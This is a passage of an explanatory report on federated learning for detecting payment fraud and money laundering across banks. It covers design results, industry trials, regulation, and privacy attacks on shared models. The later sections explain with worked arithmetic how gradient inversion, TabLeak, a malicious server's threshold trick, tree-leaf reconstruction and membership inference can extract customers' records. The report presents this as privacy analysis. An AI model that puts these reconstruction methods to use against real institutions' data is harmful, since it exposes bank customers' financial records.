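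Abadi and colleagues prove that the protocol reveals nothing beyond a defined list of disclosures if all parties are honest-but-curious. But the list includes whatever SecureBoost itself reveals, and the proof covers only one curious party at a time. If the network and the collector worked together, they could use the identifiers to link flags to named customers, and only the random changes would protect those customers. The proof also doesn't cover a bank that sends false flags.

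### How well Starlit worked

The team trained Starlit on about 4 million payments and 500,000 account records, and tested it on about 700,000 payments. The model used the four values from the collector and seven features from the network, such as the amount, the hour and how often the two banks dealt with each other. It had ten trees, and its settings included GOSS, which speeds up training by keeping the payments with the largest errors and only a sample of the rest.

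| Payments sampled | GOSS setting | Tree depth | AUPRC | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.1 hours |
| 40% | Off | 3 | 0.47 | 2.8 hours |
| 100% | 0.1 | 3 | 0.58 | 2.2 hours |
| 40% | 0.3 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.5 hours |
| 40% | 0.1 | 5 | 0.65 | 1.1 hours |

Deeper trees, which can combine more facts about a payment, gave the best score and took almost no extra time. Raising the GOSS sampling setting from 0.1 to 0.3 improved the score considerably, but turning GOSS off removed the improvement, which is hard to explain because doing so keeps even more payments. With only ten trees, some of these differences may be due to chance. The team did not try to tune the model for accuracy.

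Starlit's best score is higher than the paper's baseline of 0.47, but that baseline is the same training method with shallower trees. The paper gives no score for the network training alone, so the results do not show how much the banks' information helped.

Starlit's main practical advantage is that only two parties take part in training, however many banks are involved. If a bank fails to respond, its values are missing, but the others can continue. Abadi and colleagues contrast this with a rival neural-network design in which every pair of banks shares a key and one missing message disrupts the training.

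Visa Research, which won a special recognition prize, took another approach. It reduced the flag, the only extra field the banks had, to "normal" or "abnormal". As NIST describes the system, the network calculates two updates for each payment, one for each possible flag, and a cryptographic protocol selects the right one without revealing the flag. The method depends on the banks having so little to add, because with ten yes-or-no facts about an account, the network would need 1,024 versions of each update.

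### Combining richer facts: HybridFL

Besides an account's flag, banks know its age, its usual payments and any earlier suspicions about it. The American team that came third had the banks train a shared neural network to summarise such facts, and combined the summaries with Swift's data (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023, *A Privacy-Preserving Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Financial Crime Detection*). *HybridFL* (Khan, ten Thij and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar design and measures what the banks' data added.

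In HybridFL, each bank has two encoders, one for accounts that send money and one for accounts that receive it, because suspicious behaviour looks different in the two roles. Each encoder is a small neural network that turns an account's record into a short list of numbers called an embedding. For the £2,400 payment, Bank A would send the payment network 64 numbers about the payer, and Bank B would send 64 about the payee. The payment network's own encoder produces a further 64 from the payment details. Another neural network, the fusion head, calculates the probability of fraud from all 192 numbers.

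To train the system, the network compares this probability with the label and calculates how each of the 192 numbers should change to reduce the error. It sends each bank the corrections for that bank's 64 numbers, and the bank uses them to adjust its encoder. At the end of each round, the banks combine their encoders by federated averaging, which works because they all hold the same kinds of facts about accounts. Averaging also keeps the meaning of the 64 numbers consistent across banks.

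The team tested HybridFL on two synthetic datasets. One came from AMLSim, which simulates bank customers and money launderers, and had two banks and 63,330 payments, about 30% of them fraudulent. The other, the Swift challenge data, had ten banks and 810,563 payments, about one in 900 of them anomalous.

| Data | Model | Precision | Recall | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLSim | Network alone | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
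| AMLSim | HybridFL | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| AMLSim | Pooled | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Swift | Network alone | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Swift | HybridFL | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Swift | Pooled | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

On both datasets, HybridFL closed about 70% of the AUPRC gap between training on the network's data alone and training on pooled data. Khan and colleagues describe HybridFL's shortfall against the pooled model as larger on the Swift data than on AMLSim, but measured by AUPRC it was smaller, at 0.06 on Swift and 0.11 on AMLSim. They attribute the shortfall to learning the banks' embeddings separately and synchronising them only occasionally.

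The jump in recall on the Swift data, from 0.19 to 0.75, exaggerates the benefit because both figures use a fixed threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, the network's own model raised very few alerts, none of them false. Its AUPRC of 0.65 shows that a lower threshold would have found many more anomalies with reasonable precision.

Even the rise in AUPRC may overstate what the banks contributed. In the challenge data, the banks' records contain only names, addresses and flags, so the other facts that HybridFL assigns to the banks, such as how many payments an account has sent and how quickly money leaves it, must come from the payment records, which the network already has. The network's own model used only the amount, currency and length of the payment chain. If it had also used these account histories, it would probably have scored higher without any help from the banks. Real banks, however,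 also see card payments, cash withdrawals and transfers that never pass through Swift, so their histories would be more informative than the network's.

In HybridFL, the network receives the embeddings unencrypted and with no other protection, though the team plans to add privacy measures. A live system would also need both banks to respond before it could score a payment, whereas in a horizontal federation each bank can score its customers' payments on its own.

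### Following money through several banks

Starlit and HybridFL assess a payment by its own details and the two accounts involved, but laundering often shows only in the pattern that many payments form. Examples are a fan-in, where many accounts pay into one, a fan-out, where one account pays many, and a cycle, where money passes through several accounts and returns to where it started. Graph methods search for these patterns by treating accounts as points and payments as arrows between them. *Towards Federated Graph Learning for Collaborative Financial Crimes Detection* (2019) reports that researchers had already demonstrated a federated version at a 2019 event of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

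A graph neural network gives each account a state, which is a list of numbers. In the first layer, it updates the state using the account's payments. In the second layer, it also uses the updated states of the accounts at the other end of those payments, so the result reflects activity two steps away. Each further layer adds another step. But a bank cannot calculate the full state of an account at another bank, because it does not see all of that account's payments.

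Ceydeli, Wang and Atasu (2026), in *Federated Layer-Wise Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection*, had institutions send each other these states at every layer and return the corresponding corrections during training. They first tested this by looking for seven kinds of pattern in artificial graphs of 8,192 accounts divided among 15 institutions.

| Training method | Average AUPRC |
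|---|---|
| Each institution alone | 0.71 |
| FedAvg | 0.74 |
| FedAvg with exchange of states and corrections | 0.85 |
| Combining updates after every training step | 0.92 |
| Combining updates after every step, with exchange | 0.94 |
| Pooled | 0.97 |

FedAvg alone barely helped. With it, every institution can learn what a cycle looks like, but an institution still cannot recognise one without information about the accounts in the middle. Exchanging states helped considerably, though combining the updates more often helped even more. When the team divided the graph so that more payments crossed between institutions, exchanging states became more useful and raised the score for step-by-step training from 0.88 to 0.93.

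These graphs were much easier than real payment data, as each pattern involved between 19% and 78% of the accounts. The team also tested the exchange on AMLworld, a synthetic IBM dataset of 5.1 million payments, of which only 0.1% are laundering. The exchange improved detection with FedProx, which keeps the institutions' models close together. With FedAvg, it was unstable and made detection worse when there were 3 or 50 institutions, because the models drifted apart and the states they exchanged were no longer compatible. In *FedGraph-VASP* (2026), a similar exchange among crypto-asset firms achieved an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.45 for a method that generates artificial neighbours to replace missing ones.

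Banks may not need to exchange so much. Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* that both banks already record any payment between them. If 30 customers of Bank A have paid the same account at Bank B, Bank A can estimate that account's state from those 30 payments. They tested this on AMLworld, with its banks combined into 4 to 32 groups. With four groups, the estimates raised F1 by a median of 0.275 over a version of FedAvg that ignored payments between groups. Much of this gain comes from no longer discarding payments that the banks already had. Most of the gain remained with 32 groups, even though a group then saw on average only about a quarter of an outside account's payments.

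The researchers then tested whether it was worth sharing more. Telling other banks how many payments an account had sent and received often brought F1 up to the level of the pooled model. Sharing the exact states helped only in some cases, which depended on the pattern:

- In a fan-in, a bank sees only its own customers' payments into the account and underestimates the total. With many groups, the counts corrected this.
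- In a cycle, the payment that completes the circle may be between two other banks. Exact states helped most here.
- In a fan-out, the sender's bank already sees every payment, so neither addition was of much use.

The counts are also easier to protect. In separate simulations, sharing states stopped helping before there was enough noise for strong privacy, while the counts remained useful.

### Graphs under encryption

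Another option is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server run a model on data that stays encrypted. Effendi and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Graph-Based Machine Learning with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, tried it on small samples from AMLworld. They could not convert their graph neural network into an encrypted form because the software lacked an operation the network needed. Instead, they calculated graph features, such as how many accounts pay into a given account, and gave them to boosted trees.

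On a sample of 5,491 payments, of which 5.7% were illicit, simple counts of this kind raised F1 from 0.31 to 0.39. The reported recall corresponds to finding 29 of 116 illicit test payments instead of 22. Adding more complex features, including cycles, lowered F1 slightly. Encryption did not change the scores but made the model 15,000 to 166,000 times slower. With the simple counts, it increased the time to score the test payments from 0.02 seconds to almost nine minutes.

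The researchers trained the model on unencrypted data and calculated the graph features from all the banks' combined payments before encryption. Separate banks would first need a private way to calculate those features, since none of them has all the payments.

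## Have banks put it into use, and what are the alternatives?

Banks have tested federated fraud detection repeatedly, but there is little public evidence that it catches fraud in their daily work. Swift's trials involved 13 institutions and used artificial payments. As alternatives, five banks in Singapore are pooling their records, and the US government is encouraging banks to tell each other directly about suspected fraud.

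### Swift's trials

In May 2024, Swift (2024) announced two AI experiments. One used customers' live payment traffic to improve Swift's own fraud-screening service, Payment Controls, and didn't involve federated learning. For the other, Swift brought together ten institutions, including Deutsche Bank, HSBC and BNY Mellon, to try training a model jointly.

By December the group had grown to 12, with Google Cloud as a partner. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes a plan in which Swift would act as the server and training would start from Swift's existing anomaly detection model. Rhino Health would supply the federated learning software, and Capgemini would install it. The server would run in secure hardware and use secure aggregation to hide each bank's contribution.

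This is a horizontal federation, unlike the vertical one in the prize challenge. The banks hold the fraud labels, which is more realistic than giving them to Swift, but a bank still can't see the other end of a payment.

Swift (2025) announced the results in September 2025. By then, 13 institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo, had trained the model on ten million artificial transactions. The model was "twice as effective" at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data.

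Swift does not define "effective" in the announcement. The natural reading is that the joint model found twice as many frauds, but the value of that depends on the number of false alarms. In this example, with invented counts, both joint models find twice as many of 1,000 frauds as the single-bank model:

| | Frauds found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-bank model | 300 | 300 | 0.50 |
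| Joint model, first case | 600 | 300 | 0.67 |
| Joint model, second case | 600 | 5,400 | 0.10 |

The first joint model is a large improvement, but the second may not be, since the single bank might have found the same 600 frauds by lowering its threshold.

A model can double the share of frauds found only if the earlier model found no more than half. In the Japanese trial on real records, the local model found between 59% and 84% of frauds, depending on the number of alerts, so doubling was impossible. If Swift was measuring the share of frauds found, its single-bank model was weaker than the Japanese one, or its artificial frauds were harder to detect. This may be because each bank had examples of only some types of fraud, as in the NVIDIA simulation, but Swift's announcement does not explain how it distributed the frauds.

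The announcement compares the joint model only with one trained at a single institution. But Swift sees payments across its whole network and already had a trained model before the federation began. The most useful comparison for a bank deciding whether to join would be with that model, or with the AI-enhanced version of Payment Controls that Swift launched in early 2025. Swift's companion article (2025) refers readers to an eBook for the full results.

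Swift had also planned to use the pilot to test privacy, by checking that data "cannot be re-engineered" out of the trained models, a spokesperson told the trade publication GTR (*Swift signs up major banks to AI fraud prevention pilots*). Swift's 2025 announcement describes the system as private and secure from end to end, but reports no attempt to attack it.

Swift plans to recruit more institutions and then run a second phase on real transactions. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that this phase has begun.

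### Claims of live use

In live use, a jointly trained model would score customers' payments as they happen, and investigators would act on its alerts. The Japanese trials of DeepProtect used real records but not live payments, so they do not show whether joint training keeps working when criminals adapt or a bank changes its systems.

The Chinese internet-only bank WeBank released FATE, an open-source software package for federated learning, in 2019. FATE's developers have described uses in lending to small businesses and in detecting money laundering across several banks. FATE is general-purpose software, so even a large number of users would not show how many run it on live payments or how much fraud it catches.

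Consilient, an American company founded in 2020, sells models for detecting money laundering that are trained on data from several institutions without moving it. The claims about their performance come from the company itself. No independent study of either FATE or Consilient appears to have compared a bank's live alerts before and after joining, with the same number of alerts to investigate.

### Pooling records in Singapore

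The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has chosen to pool banks' data. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Collaborates With Banking Industry To Harness Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the MAS announcement of 4 May 2026. Five banks are contributing past transactions to a secure environment that MAS provides, and the government's technology agency and the police are partners. The aim is to find out whether models trained on the combined records are better at identifying risky payments and accounts. Only authorised staff have access, under continuous monitoring, and MAS has promised to delete all the data when the project ends.

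The trial was still running on 18 November, when Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong, who chairs MAS, spoke about it at a conference. Chiang (2026) reports in *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* that Gan justified the project by saying a victim's money can pass through several institutions within minutes. MAS will start a design study in early 2027 on how a shared system would operate and who would govern it, so a permanent system is still some way off. MAS has not yet published detection results.

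Pooling data is clearly better for following money from bank to bank, as Ceydeli and colleagues showed in tests on artificial graphs. A pooled model is also easier to correct, because researchers can look at the records behind a strange result and fix problems such as two banks defining a field differently.

The drawback is that one place holds sensitive records from every bank. MAS reduces the risk by hashing account numbers, and states that only the bank that contributed a number can identify the account. Ordinary hashing would not ensure this, because a ten-digit account number has only ten billion possible values, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in under a minute and look for matches. Adding a secret key prevents such guessing. But if every bank uses a different key, the same account has a different code at each bank, and analysts can no longer follow money between them.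 If all the banks use the same key, any bank that gained access to the pooled data could decode the others' accounts. MAS mentions cryptographic protection without explaining how it deals with this problem, so privacy depends heavily on the controls over who can see the data.

### Telling other banks directly

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions that register for the scheme share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from being sued for doing so. Banks had hesitated to use it for fraud because they were unsure whether the protection applied. On 12 June 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced new guidance from its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) confirming that they may share information about suspected fraud.

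Banks may share many kinds of information. The Treasury's examples include surveillance footage, IP addresses, several accounts with the same identifying details, and a large transfer soon after a customer adds a new payee. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that banks may share personal details, report attempted payments and exchange information while a fraud is happening. A bank needs only a suspicion and doesn't have to trace the stolen money first. It may also warn a bank that has no known connection with the suspect, and that bank could then refuse to open an account.

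In the running example, Bank B might discover that its nine-day-old account belongs to a money mule. It could send the account number and the holder's name to Bank A within minutes, and Bank A could stop the £2,400 payment without either bank training a model.

Banks are still not allowed to reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report, a confidential notice to the government. McDermott notes that the protection covers foreign institutions only in certain situations, which makes the scheme less useful for cross-border fraud. The Federal Reserve has reminded banks that participation is voluntary. In July, the OCC's *Notification* (2026) alerted the national banks that the OCC supervises to the guidance, and McDermott's lawyers think it is not yet clear whether examiners will come to expect banks to take part.

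FinCEN could also replace the guidance. The guidance itself replaced a fact sheet from December 2020, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*. *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, welcomed the guidance but wants Congress to write the protection into law.

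Shared warnings are useful only if the recipient understands them. PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026) argues that the American payments industry has plenty of fraud data but no agreement on what the data mean. The Accredited Standards Committee X9, a standards body, has set up a forum to work on this. Federated learning has the same problem, as the trial with Resona Bank showed. An investigator who receives an unclear warning can phone the other bank and ask about it, but a training program will use an inconsistent label without detecting the inconsistency.

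### Asking about one account

Swift's 2025 trials also tested a way for banks to check suspicious accounts with each other in real time while keeping the underlying information private. Swift does not name the technique in its announcement or give figures for speed or accuracy.

Private set intersection, the protocol that Starlit uses to compare customer details, would be one way to do this. Bank A would scramble the number of the account about to receive £2,400, and the protocol would compare it with other banks' scrambled lists of suspicious accounts. Bank A would learn whether there was a match without the other banks learning which account it had asked about.

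Even a one-word "yes" tells Bank A that another bank suspects a particular person, who may be innocent. A bank could also submit thousands of account numbers and gradually reconstruct the others' lists. The system would need to limit queries and perhaps require proof that each one relates to a real payment. Encryption also cannot correct a mistaken entry, and one bank's error could lead several others to refuse the same customer.

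### How the methods compare

| Method | How soon other banks benefit | What a bank reveals | What the method can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training (horizontal) | After the next round of training and its release | An update, and whatever the shared model gives away | New payments that resemble past frauds |
| Pooling | Immediately with a live feed, later with historical records | Payment records, often with coded identities | Similar payments, and chains across banks |
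| Direct sharing | Within minutes of a suspicion | Details of the people and accounts under suspicion | Those people and accounts, or a method of fraud described in the warning |
| Encrypted query | Before the payment leaves | An answer about one account | Accounts that another bank already suspects |

Joint training is the slowest way for banks to share information about a particular account. Suppose Bank B identifies a mule account at 10:00 and a victim at Bank A tries to pay into it at 10:05. A warning or a query could stop the payment. A model update would arrive too late, and the shared model should not memorise account numbers anyway.

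The criminals may then open another account under a new name, which no bank has listed, so a query finds nothing. A jointly trained model may still recognise a payment to that account as fraud if it resembles earlier cases, for example in how the customer's behaviour changes just before a large transfer. This is the main reason to train a model as well as exchange warnings. Vertical training can also combine facts from both banks, if both can supply them in time.

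Direct sharing is also a poor source of training data. Section 314(b) covers information about suspected crime, but a classifier also needs many ordinary payments to learn what legitimate behaviour looks like. If a bank added other banks' reported frauds to its own records, the model might learn to recognise those banks' data formats instead of fraud.

### Are updates and models personal data?

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may apply to the updates and models that leave a bank, even if customer records stay there. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If an update or a model meets this definition, every party that handles it needs a legal basis for doing so, and the rules on security, customers' rights and transfers outside the EU apply.

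The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed trained models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It rejected the view that a model is always anonymous because it consists only of numbers. For a model trained on personal data to count as anonymous, two probabilities must be insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
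- that someone could obtain such data, deliberately or by accident, through queries to the model

The assessment must consider all means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities decide case by case and can ask for evidence, such as the results of simulated attacks. A fraud model that only returns a score to a few bank employees may therefore pass the assessment more easily than the same model would in a federation where every participant receives the model's full weights.

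The opinion is about models, but its reasoning seems to apply to updates too. An update may reveal more than the finished model because it comes from a single bank and sometimes from a small batch of payments.

A later judgment makes the answer depend partly on who holds the information. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU authority that deals with failing banks. The board had sent the consulting firm Deloitte comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. The court held that such data could be personal for the board, which could link the codes to names, but not for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. However, the board's duty to tell the shareholders and creditors who would receive their data depended on whether the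 data were personal for the board when it collected them, not on whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

This suggests that in a federation, an update could be personal data for the bank that made it but not for a server that sees only an encrypted contribution to a total. A server that can read each update would have a weaker case that the updates are not personal data for it, particularly if it also holds payment records that help it identify customers, as a payment network does. Either way, the bank might still have to tell its customers about the server. No court appears to have ruled on a federated fraud model, so this remains an interpretation.

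A federation would not be prohibited if its shared model counted as personal data. The GDPR recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, which can provide a legal basis if the processing is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh it. Each bank needs a legal basis for training on its own records in any case. The European Data Protection Board also expects an organisation that deploys someone else's model to check appropriately whether the developer processed the training data lawfully. In a federation, every bank deploys a model that the others helped to train, so one member's unlawful use of records could become a problem for all of them. Because the shared model changes with each training round, the result of an anonymity test may no longer hold after the banks train the model on new customers' data.

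## What can an attacker learn about the training data?

Whether an update or a model counts as personal data depends partly on what an attacker could extract from it. NIST's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) divides the known attacks into those on the updates participants send during training and those on the finished model. A curious server operator can collect a new update from each bank every round, while more people may have access to the finished model.

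### Why an update gives away a record

Suppose a bank trains on a single payment of £120, the customer's third that day. To the model, this payment is *x* = (120, 3). A neuron in the model's first layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results together and adds one more number, called the bias. To improve the model, the bank calculates a gradient, which shows how much the error would change if it changed each weight or the bias slightly. If *d* is the rate at which the error changes with the neuron's sum, the gradient for each weight is *d* times the input that the weight multiplies, and the gradient for the bias is just *d*. With *d* = 0.2:

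weight gradient = *d* · *x* = 0.2 × (120, 3) = (24, 0.6)

bias gradient = *d* = 0.2

A server that receives both can divide one by the other and get (120, 3), the exact payment, without knowing anything about the bank or its customers. Sending changed weights instead of gradients makes no difference after a single training step, because the change is the gradient times a constant, which cancels out in the division. Banks usually rescale their fields before training, so the server would also need the scaling to turn its result back into pounds.

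When a batch contains more than one payment, the division gives a blend of them. Suppose the batch also contains a £40 payment, the customer's first that day, with *d* = 0.3. The weight gradients add up to (36, 0.9) and the bias gradients to 0.5, so the division gives (72, 1.8), which matches neither payment. But many networks use neurons that output zero when their sum is negative, and a payment that leaves a neuron at zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradients. If only one payment in a batch activates a particular neuron, the division for that neuron again gives an exact copy of that payment.

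Each payment's share of the blend depends on its *d*, so payments that the model gets badly wrong count most. In the earlier focal loss example, the model was 99% confident about 199 legitimate payments and missed one fraud. With cross-entropy, the legitimate payments together have about twice the fraud's weight, but with focal loss they have less than a thousandth of it, so the blend is almost a copy of the fraudulent payment. Focal loss can therefore make rare frauds easier to read from an update, at least if the bank sends an update after every batch.

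### Reconstructing a whole batch

When several payments activate every neuron, an honest-but-curious server can still try gradient inversion by optimisation, a method of repeated guessing:

1. The server makes up a batch of payments, usually from random numbers.
2. It calculates the update that this batch would have produced with the current shared model.
3. It measures the difference between that update and the one the bank sent.
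4. It adjusts the made-up payments slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats the process thousands of times.

If the two updates end up nearly identical, the made-up payments may be close to the real ones. Larger batches make the real payments harder to recover because many different batches can produce almost the same update. A batch of 32 payments with 50 fields each has 1,600 unknown values, fewer than the 2,500 or more weights in a small fraud network. A batch of 128 has 6,400. Having more weights than unknowns does not guarantee success, since the gradients contain some of the same information, but a larger network generally gives the attacker more information.

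Inversion is also harder when a client trains for several steps before returning its model, because the server has only the model it sent and the model it received, and must estimate the steps in between.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested inversion on image models in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They found that an honest-but-curious server was unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, performance-optimised models, even when the update came from a single image. They left open whether this applies to other kinds of data. There is good reason to doubt that it applies to payments, because a payment may have only 50 values, whereas a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000.

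Uncertainty about the risk can stop a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model on tabular records to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that inversion would be difficult but could expose patients' information, and the project did not continue. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, as long as participants assess the specific risks.

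### TabLeak: reconstructing tables

An attacker reconstructing tables faces two problems that do not arise with images. First, tables mix numbers with categories, and the attacker cannot move a guess slightly from "supermarket" towards "petrol station". Second, the attacker cannot check the result by eye, as they could with a badly reconstructed photograph that looks like noise, because a wrong payment of £75 at a supermarket looks as plausible as the right one.

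*TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) gets around both problems. The attack replaces each category with probabilities, such as 70% supermarket and 30% petrol station, which it can adjust gradually. It also repeats the reconstruction from different random starts and combines the results. Where the runs agree on a field, the value is usually right, so the attacker can tell which fields to trust.

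The experiments used a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and four datasets, covering the US census, German credit applicants, law-school admissions and health records. The table shows the census results when the attacker knew the labels and the bank sent an update after each batch. A number counts as recovered if it is within about a third of a standard deviation of the true value. For the informed guess, each field is drawn from its actual distribution in the data, without using the update.

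| Records per batch | Fields recovered | Informed guess | Surest quarter of categories | Surest quarter of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.2% | 53.9% | 99.7% | 97.2% |
| 32 | 79.3% | 58.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| 128 | 71.4% | 61.2% | 94.3% | 93.5% |

With eight records, the attack recovered nearly everything from the update. With 128, it was only ten percentage points more accurate overall than an informed guess, but it could still pick out a quarter of the fields and recover over 93% of them correctly. Some of these fields may be easy to guess anyway, such as the country of birth in US census data.

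The size of the network mattered too. With batches of 32, three layers of 400 neurons raised recovery to 89.6%, while the attack failed completely against a model with a single layer. Recovery fell from 79.1% at the start of training to 64.5% by the fifteenth pass through the data. This decline gives banks little protection, because a server can save the earliest updates.

TabLeak tested FedAvg with a participant that trained on 32 records before sending its update. The attack recovered 80.7% of the fields when the participant made one pass over the records and 72.8% when it made ten, compared with 57.7% for an informed guess. But a simulated bank in the NVIDIA study trained on 200,000 payments before sending each update, more than 6,000 times as many. TabLeak's results show that small batches of tabular data are unsafe, but they are weak evidence about updates from that many records.

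For the same reason, the paper's most alarming estimate is overstated. The estimate is that an attack could expose at least 65 million people, a quarter of US adults, if every US adult banked with a member of a federation. The quarter comes from the share of fields that TabLeak recovers with confidence, not the share of people, and the estimate assumes that every bank sends updates from small batches.

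### What a dishonest server can add

A malicious server can send banks a model designed to separate their records. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving all first-layer neurons the same weights but different biases, so that each neuron responds only to records above its own threshold.

For example, suppose a batch contains payments of £40, £120 and £900. The server sets one neuron to respond to payments over £100 and another to payments over £150. The £120 and £900 payments both contribute to the first neuron's gradients, but only the £900 payment contributes to the second's. If the £900 payment is the customer's second that day and has *d* = 0.5, the server calculates:

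| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Over £100 | (474, 1.6) | 0.7 |
| Over £150 | (450, 1.0) | 0.5 |
| Difference | (24, 0.6) | 0.2 |

Dividing the last row gives (120, 3), the same payment as before. The subtraction works only if a payment has the same *d* at both neurons, after allowing for known differences in scale. The server ensures this by choosing the weights in the later layers.

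The server must still determine whether one payment or several lie between two thresholds. In the next round, it adds more thresholds between them and changes some of the later weights, which changes each payment's *d*. If two payments still lie between the same thresholds, their new blend has different proportions and is inconsistent with the old one. If each payment is now separate, its result is consistent with the previous round. The server can therefore confirm a reconstruction is correct without seeing the original.

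In a test on 2,048 census records, the attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and confirmed them all in the twelfth. It also recovered people's incomes, which the model was learning to predict. After four rounds, an earlier attack had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records but had also produced about 430 false ones that it couldn't distinguish from the correct ones.

The participant in this test took one training step on all its data each round. In another test, it had 1,024 records and trained in batches of 128. The attack recovered 560 records when the participant went through its data once per round. With five passes per round, the attack recovered about 259, along with about 27 false records. The learning rate was very low, so the participant's copy of the model changed little during training. A higher rate would probably have hidden more records.

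The network in these tests had 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The NVIDIA study's fraud network had 64, so the attack could separate at most 64 payments per round. Over that study's 20 rounds, it could isolate fewer than 1,300 of a bank's 200,000 payments, which would still be a serious breach.

Banks can look for such tampering before they train. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check of the model's parameters and argues that, with such checks, altered models are not a serious threat in practice. In this case, a bank would only have to check whether every neuron in the first layer had the same weights. It could also test the model on past payments, although poor results would not be suspicious in the first few rounds.

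### Reading records from decision trees

Decision trees have no gradients for individual weights, but in some federations every bank can see the tests in each tree and the totals at its leaves. *TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025) used this information to reconstruct other participants' records. The attacker is a participant that follows the protocol, so encrypting the updates on their way to the server would not stop the attack.

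The attack starts with the first tree, when every record has the same predicted probability, *p*. The attacker can therefore work backwards from the sums *G* and *H* at each leaf:

number of records = *H* / (*p*(1 − *p*))

number of frauds = *p* × number of records − *G*

In the earlier example of a jointly trained tree, *p* was 0.5 and Bank B had *G* = −20 and *H* = 15 at one leaf. The formulas give 15 / 0.25 = 60 payments and 0.5 × 60 + 20 = 50 frauds, the exact numbers in the example. The tests leading to the leaf also reveal, for instance, that each payment was over £1,000 and involved an account less than ten days old. Later trees narrow these ranges. For each tree, the attacker looks for the assignment of records to leaves that best matches the totals.

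The researchers attacked five federated tree systems, usually with three participants, and measured recovery the same way as TabLeak. Using all the fields, they recovered 73% to 87% of the values in a stroke dataset and 54% to 73% in a smaller diabetes dataset. For the five most important fields in the stroke data, recovery reached 96%. However, they had added synthetic stroke cases to balance the data, which would make almost half of the training records synthetic.

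How the banks build their trees determines whose records are at risk. In federated bagging, the method that did best in the Korean comparison, an attacker can work out which trees come from the same bank, though not necessarily which bank. In systems that add up the banks' totals before choosing each test, the attacker can reconstruct records only from the combined data. Recovery of those records fell only slightly as the number of participants rose from 3 to 30.

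### Was this payment in the training data?

Once training ends, an attacker may have only the finished model. NIST describes attacks that recover training images and text from such models, which is possible because large neural networks often memorise examples. Membership inference is a more modest attack, in which the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. For most payments, a match reveals only that the customer used one of the participating banks. A match would be far more damaging if the banks had trained the model only on the accounts of confirmed money mules, because it would reveal that a bank had identified the account holder as a mule.

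Membership inference works because models often do better on records they have trained on. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) describes two versions. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's scores and looks for unusual confidence. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and calculates the gradient a record would produce, which is usually smaller if the model has trained on it.

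A model's high confidence on a payment is, alone, weak evidence that the payment was in the training data, since some payments are easy to classify even if the model was not trained on them. The attacker in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains many models, some with the record and some without, and checks whether the target model's score for that record looks more like the scores from the first group or the second.

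They also argue that accuracy is a poor measure of such attacks. Consider two attacks on 1,000 payments from the training data and 1,000 others (the counts are invented):

| | Training payments flagged | Other payments flagged | Accuracy | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 550 | 450 | 55% | 55% |
| Attack 2 | 100 | 1 | 55% | 99% |

Both attacks have almost the same accuracy, but the first is little better than chance for any given payment, while the second identifies 100 payments with near certainty. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of non-members. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this measure, and theirs was ten times as powerful. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes this measure as the usual way to evaluate attacks.

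A federation gives the attacker more evidence, because the server and the participants see the model change from round to round. *United We Defend* (2026) tests seven attacks that use these changes. One measures how quickly the model's loss on a record falls over the rounds. Another compares the target bank's update with those of other participants, which show how the record would look if it had not been in the training data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) points out that differences between banks can also help the attacker. If only one bank has customers who send large sums abroad, signs of such a payment in the shared model point to that bank.

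### Explanations of fraud decisions

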